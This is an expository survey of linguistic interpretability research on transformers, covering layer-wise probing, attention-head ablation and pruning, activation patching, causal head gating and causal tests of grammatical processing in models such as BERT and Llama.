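Most layer-by-layer studies of newer models do not repeat all eight tasks, so they test only parts of the pipeline claim. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the dictionary word behind a form, such as "walk" for "walked").

For English, a simple linear classifier identified inflection with at least about 90% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy on lexemes started at 80% to 100% and fell in the upper layers, most steeply in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. The inflection results contradict a pipeline in which grammatical information belongs to one stage.

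Li and Subramani acknowledge that the comparison between lexemes and inflections is uneven, because there are far more lexemes to choose from. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, and they concluded that the high accuracy on lexemes came mostly from surface correlations. Part of this result follows from the control task, which gives each word form an arbitrary label. Predicting lexemes also largely requires memorizing one label per word form, since "walked" always belongs to the lexeme "walk", so accuracy on the two tasks is bound to be similar.

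They also compared the layers' full vectors with the outputs of the attention heads alone. In the middle layers, classifiers identified the lexeme 60% to 90% of the time from the full vectors but only 20% to 40% from the attention outputs. Studying only the attention outputs therefore misses much of the information about individual words, which the residual connections preserve.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found an order that resembles the pipeline. They used the layers of five encoders similar to BERT and five models that generate text, the largest being Qwen3-32B, to predict 58 properties of words, most of them ratings and reaction times from psychological experiments. Properties related to how often people use a word were easiest to predict from lower layers, and emotional tone, concreteness and other aspects of meaning from later ones. The order was similar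 across models, with rank correlations above 0.3 for every pair of models and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type.

The exact depth was much less stable. When the researchers embedded a word in real sentences, the scores stayed at 80% to 90% of their maximum through large parts of the network. When they gave the model the word alone, the scores varied more and peaked later. The choice of method changed the results about as much as the choice of model. The best layer also depended on the scoring measure. In the encoders, it was in the last fifth of the layers for 30% of the properties by plain accuracy, but for only 7% by selectivity. The study concerns single words, so it supports an order from word frequency to word meaning but doesn't test whether parsing comes before semantic roles or coreference.

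Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for a layered organization without training a classifier in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Penn had also worked on the 2022 critique of the pipeline). For each token in a text, they computed how closely its vector's direction matched those of the other tokens' vectors, and checked whether this predicted the other vectors' lengths. They called a token a repelling magnet if the vectors pointing in a similar direction to its own tended to be short, and an attracting magnet if those vectors tended to be long.

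In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-3B, function words such as "the" and "was" tended to be repelling magnets, with a correlation as high as 0.8 that declined in deeper layers. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that models process syntax early. But function words are also the most frequent words in English, so word frequency could produce the same correlation.

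They then removed strong repelling magnets in BERT's early layers and strong attracting ones in its late layers by setting their vectors to zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of random tokens. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of versions of BERT trained for part-of-speech tagging and for judging whether a film review is positive.

| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Reviews, random tokens | Reviews, magnets |
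|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

Early magnets mattered much more for tagging, and late magnets mattered more for the reviews. These results show what the trained model depends on, which a probing classifier's accuracy does not. However, the contrast at layer 1 is smaller than it looks, because guessing gets half of the reviews right. At 61.1% accuracy, the model had lost most of its ability to classify them, so the earliest magnets were important for both tasks. The contrast is much clearer at layer 2.

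The late layers are harder to interpret. Tagging requires a label for every token, and a model trained for it may have determined those labels long before layer 10. Judging a whole review requires combining information from many words, which takes more layers even if none of them specializes in meaning. Slobodkin and colleagues raised the same alternative explanation for the expected layer, and a single syntactic task can't rule it out. A better test would be a grammatical task that depends on distant words, such as choosing the verb form that follows "the key to the cabinets".

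## Do models use the heads that look linguistic?

BERT's head 8-10 picks out the verb for most direct objects, but this does not show that BERT relies on it. Later layers might not use the head's output, or might get the same information from another head or a feed-forward network. A head whose attention map looks meaningless might also be essential. To test whether a model relies on a head, a researcher has to alter the head and see how the model's output changes.

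### Ablation, pruning and activation patching

To ablate, or disable, head 8-10, a researcher sets its output to zero at every position and measures how much BERT's accuracy on a set of MNLI pairs changes. Later layers may never have received an output of zero from this head, so some researchers use the head's average output over many texts instead. Both methods remove everything the head does, so if accuracy falls, BERT needs the head, but not necessarily for finding objects.

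Pruning permanently removes many heads, usually starting with the least important, to test how few a model can work with. For example, a researcher might cut BERT from 144 heads to 72. Some pruning methods keep training the model as they remove heads, so the remaining heads can take on new functions.

Activation patching replaces a value inside the model with another one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses the term broadly to include replacement by zeros or averages, but the new value often comes from a run on a different input. Suppose a model continues "the key to the cabinets" with "is" and "the keys to the cabinets" with "are". A researcher stores one head's output from the second run and inserts it during the first. If "are" becomes more likely, the head's output carries information about the subject's number that the model uses. Patching from another run is thus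 more specific than ablation, and it inserts an output that the head really produces.

Patching needs controls, because inserting any output from another run can disturb a model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls. The first patches the same heads with outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains unrelated words, which shows how much of the effect doesn't depend on the specific words. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the group.

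### Removing heads from BERT and a translation model

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested BERT on NLI directly. They trained the 12-layer version on MNLI, gave each head a mask variable ξₕ, and computed the output of an attention layer as

Σₕ ξₕ Attₕ(x)

where Attₕ(x) is the output of head h. Setting ξₕ to 0 removes the head, and 1 leaves it unchanged. They also tested a transformer that translates English into French.

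Most heads made little difference when Michel and colleagues removed them one at a time. In the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, only 8 of 96 heads had a statistically significant effect at the 1% level, and four of those raised the BLEU score when each was removed alone. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests. The largest drop from removing one of these heads was 0.53 BLEU, from a score of 36.05.

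They then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. In BERT, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.96% to a gain of 0.10%, and none of the changes was significant. This was also true when they chose the best head on one set of MNLI pairs and tested it on another. The translation model lost 13.56 BLEU when they kept only the best head in its top layer of cross-attention from the French words to the English ones.

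To remove heads from all layers together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the model's loss L is to the mask variable:

Iₕ = average of |∂L/∂ξₕ| = average of |Attₕ(x) · ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)|

The score used to rank the heads is a gradient multiplied by a value, like several saliency measures for input words, but computed for a whole head. Removing about 40% of BERT's heads or 20% of the translation model's in this order caused no noticeable loss in performance, but removing more caused a sharp drop. So although most of BERT's heads can be removed individually, they can't all be removed together.

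The results cast doubt on the idea that a head with a striking attention map must be important, but they don't show that grammatical heads are dispensable, because Michel and colleagues did not sort the heads by linguistic role. Average accuracy can also hide an effect on a few sentences. Suppose a head matters only when the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, which happens in one pair out of 200. Removing that head would lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and in their tests even a loss of 0.96% was not significant.

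Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, trained BERT separately on seven language tasks, including MNLI. Disabling certain heads improved the trained models by up to 3.2%, so some heads seem to hurt performance on a given task. That figure is the largest gain among many combinations of heads and tasks, so it probably overstates the benefit on new data.

In the same study, BERT reached 78.6% accuracy on MNLI when it started from its pretrained weights and 61.0% when it started from random ones. The 17.6-point gain from pretraining could come from any part of the network, including the grammatical heads. For six of the seven tasks, including MNLI, fine-tuning changed the attention maps most in the last two layers. The best heads for determiners and direct objects are both in layer 8, so BERT may use them for inference without changing them much, or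 it may not use them at all.

### Which heads survive pruning?

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, did sort heads by function before removing them. They trained transformers to translate from English into Russian, German and French, and studied the 48 heads of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They defined three functions:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position, in practice the previous or next word, at least 90% of the time.
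- A syntactic head finds subjects, objects, adjectives or adverbs with an accuracy at least 10% higher than the best positional rule.
- A rare-word head points to the least frequent words in the sentence.

Every model had one rare-word head in its first layer. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head attended most to the rarest word in 66% of sentences with a reasonably uncommon word.

The syntactic heads' accuracy depended on the training data. In the English–Russian model trained on subtitles, the best head linked verbs to their subjects 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the positional rule. In the model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the figures were 45% and 35%. Voita and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because subtitles contain many more sentences about "I" and "you", so the model has to identify the subject to choose the right Russian verb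 form. In WMT, 91% of subjects are in the third person. They did not test this explanation, but it would connect a head's grammatical accuracy with what the translation task requires.

For the pruning, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate gₕ between 0 and 1 and continued to train the encoder with the loss

translation loss + λ Σₕ (1 − P(gₕ = 0))

During this training the gates are random, and the model learns the probability that each one is exactly zero. The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, so a larger λ removes more of them. By the end of training, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed. The decoder, which writes the translation, stayed fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads.

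The English–Russian model trained on WMT lost only 0.15 BLEU when pruning left 10 of its 48 encoder heads, and the subtitle model lost 0.25 with four left. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads with all three functions. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialized heads are pruned last and contribute most to translation quality.

Later summaries disagree about how important the positional heads are. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that Voita and colleagues found them to be among the least important. Voita and colleagues reported the opposite. They wrote that pruning removed heads with clear positional and syntactic functions last. Before pruning, they had also estimated each head's importance by tracing the score of the predicted word back through the network, and the positional heads largely ranked highest.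 They did not say whether positional or syntactic heads matter more.

This is good evidence that translation benefits from heads that follow grammar, but weaker evidence about particular heads in the original model. The encoder kept learning during pruning, and Voita and colleagues noticed that functions "drift" to other heads when few remain. For example, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations, so a syntactic head in the pruned model may have had a different function before pruning. The survival of positional heads is also weak evidence about grammar specifically, since the neighbouring word is useful for many purposes.

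Voita and colleagues also applied pruning to all 144 heads of a WMT model, including those in the decoder and cross-attention. A version pruned to 26 heads scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored only 28.41. Some heads that a trained model can do without may therefore have helped it learn.

### When other heads compensate

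A model may use a head even if removing it in an ablation test has little effect. Suppose two heads each add 2 points to the score of the correct verb form, "is", and "are" has a score of 1. With both heads, "is" scores 4 and the model picks it. If a researcher removes either head, "is" still leads by 2 to 1, so accuracy doesn't change and both heads look unimportant. If the researcher removes both, "is" drops to 0 and the model picks "are". Kadem and Zheng raise this objection to measuring importance one component at a time.

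Measuring the scores instead of the accuracy would reveal the loss in this example, because the margin shrinks from 3 to 1. But removing a head may also cause a later head to contribute more than usual, which can hide the loss even in the scores. Researchers call this self-repair, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites a study that named it the Hydra effect. When pruning includes further training, the remaining heads can also compensate by learning to do what the removed ones did.

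When heads are redundant, the question "Does the model use this head?" is ambiguous. In the example, the model uses both heads to compute the score, but it needs only one of them. Ablating heads one at a time tests only whether the model needs each one.

### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, developed a method that adjusts all heads together. They gave each head in a language model a gate between 0 and 1, kept the model itself fixed, and trained only the gates, with the loss

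−Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σₕ σ⁻¹(Gₕ)

The first term is the model's error in predicting the correct text y from the prompt x, given the gates G. The second pushes the gates towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative (σ⁻¹ increases with the gate, and the researchers limit its range). Nam and colleagues first trained the gates without the second term. Starting from those gates, they trained once with a positive λ and once with a negative λ, which gave each head two gate values, G⁺ and G⁻.

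If a head is necessary for the task, its gate stays high even under pressure to close. The gate of a head that interferes with the task stays low even under pressure to open, while the gate of a head that makes no difference follows the pressure. The table illustrates the three scores Nam and colleagues compute, using three invented heads.

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating: G⁻ | Interfering: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevant: G⁺(1 − G⁻) |
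|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about syntax, common sense and mathematics. As a check, they switched heads off in order of their scores. Predictions got worse without the facilitating heads, hardly changed without the irrelevant ones, and improved without the interfering ones.

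On the syntax questions, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant and 25.6% were facilitating (with a score of at least 0.5). The set of facilitating heads varied greatly between the ten runs of the method. The table gives the percentage of heads that were facilitating in all ten runs and in at least one.

| Model | Syntax, all runs | Syntax, at least one | Mathematics, all runs | Mathematics, at least one |
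|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.2 | 72.1 | 38.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.5 | 67.9 | 24.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.7 | 72.8 | 18.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.4 | 68.5 | 25.3 | 75.0 |

If each run had picked 25.6% of the heads at random, about 95% of all heads would have been facilitating for syntax in at least one of ten runs, and almost none in all ten. The heads actually selected varied less than that between runs, but they still varied considerably. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Mathematics depended on a larger and more stable set of heads.

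Even for a simple grammatical task, the heads that matter can depend on the prompt. Nam and colleagues had a model turn singular nouns into plurals, given either ten examples or an instruction. They trained gates on five other tasks so that the model could still learn from examples but no longer follow instructions. On the plurals, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with the instruction fell from 98% to 0%. Gates trained for the opposite effect lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but also lowered accuracy with the instruction to 21%, so the separation was incomplete.

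The method identifies which heads matter but does not show what they compute. A head that helps a model answer syntax questions does not necessarily have an attention map that follows a grammatical relation. Nam and colleagues recommend combining the method with tests of specific hypotheses.

### Changing the word order of a translation

*Separating Syntax from Language* (September 2026) tests such a hypothesis with activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the model is about to translate either "the green car" into French, where the noun comes first ("voiture verte"), or "the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first ("rode stoel"). The researchers inserted one layer's output from the Dutch run into the French run. The prompts differ in word order, language and content, so the next word shows which of these the inserted output changed. The table gives the results for Llama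 3.

| Layer patched | Most likely next word | Taken from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | "voiture" (French, "car") | nothing |
| From layer 14 | "verte" (French, "green") | word order |
| From layer 17 | "groene" (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| From layer 19 | "rode" (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and content |

At layer 14 the model starts with an adjective, as Dutch requires, but the adjective is still French. When the researchers patched single heads, the most influential were 14-25 in Llama 3 and 15-0 in Aya Expanse. Influence was spread more evenly in mGPT, where the strongest head, 11-2, had only 1.44 times the average effect. That head also affected the choice of language.

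The researchers measured each head's effect relative to the other heads in its layer, which can make a small effect look large. Averaged over the noun-phrase prompts, even patching a whole layer raised the probability of words that changed only the word order by at most 0.09 in Llama 3, 0.10 in Aya Expanse and 0.02 in mGPT. They also patched heads in only one layer of each model, so there may be influential heads in other layers.

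The researchers tested whether the heads represent word order or just the target language by replacing the output of each model's most influential head with that head's average output for another language. In a translation into French, they could use the average for Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, or for German, which doesn't. Averages from languages with a different word order shifted the predictions more than averages from languages with the same order, without making words of the other language noticeably more likely. The effect was small, and it disappeared in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse when German was the original target language.

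This is direct evidence that single heads can influence grammar. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the output, not by their attention maps, so the results don't show that looking for grammatical patterns in the maps would have turned up the same heads.

### Agreement and the feed-forward networks

Some grammatical processing may happen mainly outside the heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025) examined seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. It used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, it identified the 1% of units (single entries in the models' vectors) whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

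In a separate search of the models' components, researchers found most of the agreement units in the feed-forward networks (MLPs). They suggest that these networks tend to handle local relations, while attention tends to handle long-distance ones, such as the link between "what" and the missing object in "Brett knew what many waiters find".

This split shows where the responsive units are but not what the models need. The researchers did ablate units, but these were in each layer's output vectors, which combine the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. Setting the selected 1% to zero lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for a random 1%. The loss from zeroing the selected units ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma.

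The size of the loss depended heavily on the ablation method. When the researchers set 5% of the units to zero, the loss was 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones. When they set units to an average value instead, the losses were 7.88 and 5.82 points. In both cases, ablating random units caused most of the loss that ablating the selected units did.

Agreement must also depend partly on attention, because a feed-forward network processes each position separately. At the end of "the key to the cabinets", the network can favour "is" only if attention has already brought information about "key" to that position. The units that respond most strongly to an agreement error may come after this step.

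Graichen and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified a mechanism for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B that works in both English and Spanish. When they pushed the relevant activations for Spanish sentences in the direction of the English ones, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural.

### Causal tests of inference

The experiments by Michel and colleagues and by Kovaleva and colleagues seem to be the main causal tests of heads in transformers trained for NLI. No published study appears to have tested whether a model's NLI labels depend on heads that follow a grammatical relation, such as 8-10. *How to use and interpret activation patching* lists a 2020 study of NLI models by Geiger, Richardson and Potts, but that study is about how the models represent negation and entailment between words, not what individual heads do.

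Such a test would need sentence pairs whose label depends on the relation. "The poet quoted the diplomat" does not entail "The diplomat quoted the poet", and a model can label this pair correctly only by tracking which noun is the object. If BERT relies on head 8-10 to do this, disabling the head should lower accuracy more on these pairs than on pairs decided by a single word, such as "nap". It should also lower accuracy on these pairs more than disabling a random head in the same layer does.

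Two studies test related kinds of logical reasoning. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) examines syllogisms, in which two premises share a middle term that links the other two. It uses path patching, which measures the direct effect of one component on another. Unlike ordinary patching, this method holds the other components at their original values so that a change can't spread through the rest of the network. Head 11-10 depended strongly on four heads in layers 5 to 7. Their attention patterns showed that all four were induction heads, which help to continue repeated sequences. Part of the logical inference in this case therefore relied on copying heads rather than parsing heads.

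*A Implies B* (2024) studies reasoning with statements such as "A implies B" and also patches individual heads. However, it lets the outputs of the feed-forward networks change in response to each patch and counts those changes as part of the direct connection between two heads. Its direct effects may therefore include feed-forward processing that the other study excludes, which makes the two studies' diagrams of connected heads hard to compare.

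### How much of the evidence is causal?

Most research on grammar in transformers is still purely observational. Only about 19% of the research that Graichen and colleagues reviewed used interventions. They classed 140 of the 337 articles as mechanistic, meaning that the articles examine a model's internal components or how these develop in training. Clear evidence of grammatical knowledge appeared in 79% of the 140. English featured in 91% of the articles they reviewed and was the only language tested in 69%.

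The review covers articles up to July 2025 and excludes encoder-decoder models, including those built for translation, so it leaves out Voita and colleagues' experiments. Graichen and colleagues had hoped to summarize what the mechanistic studies show about how transformers process grammar. But they found more than 80 different methods, and when they grouped the studies by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and varied to compare. They instead recorded whether each study's authors reported evidence of grammatical knowledge, which researchers can find without showing that the model uses that knowledge.
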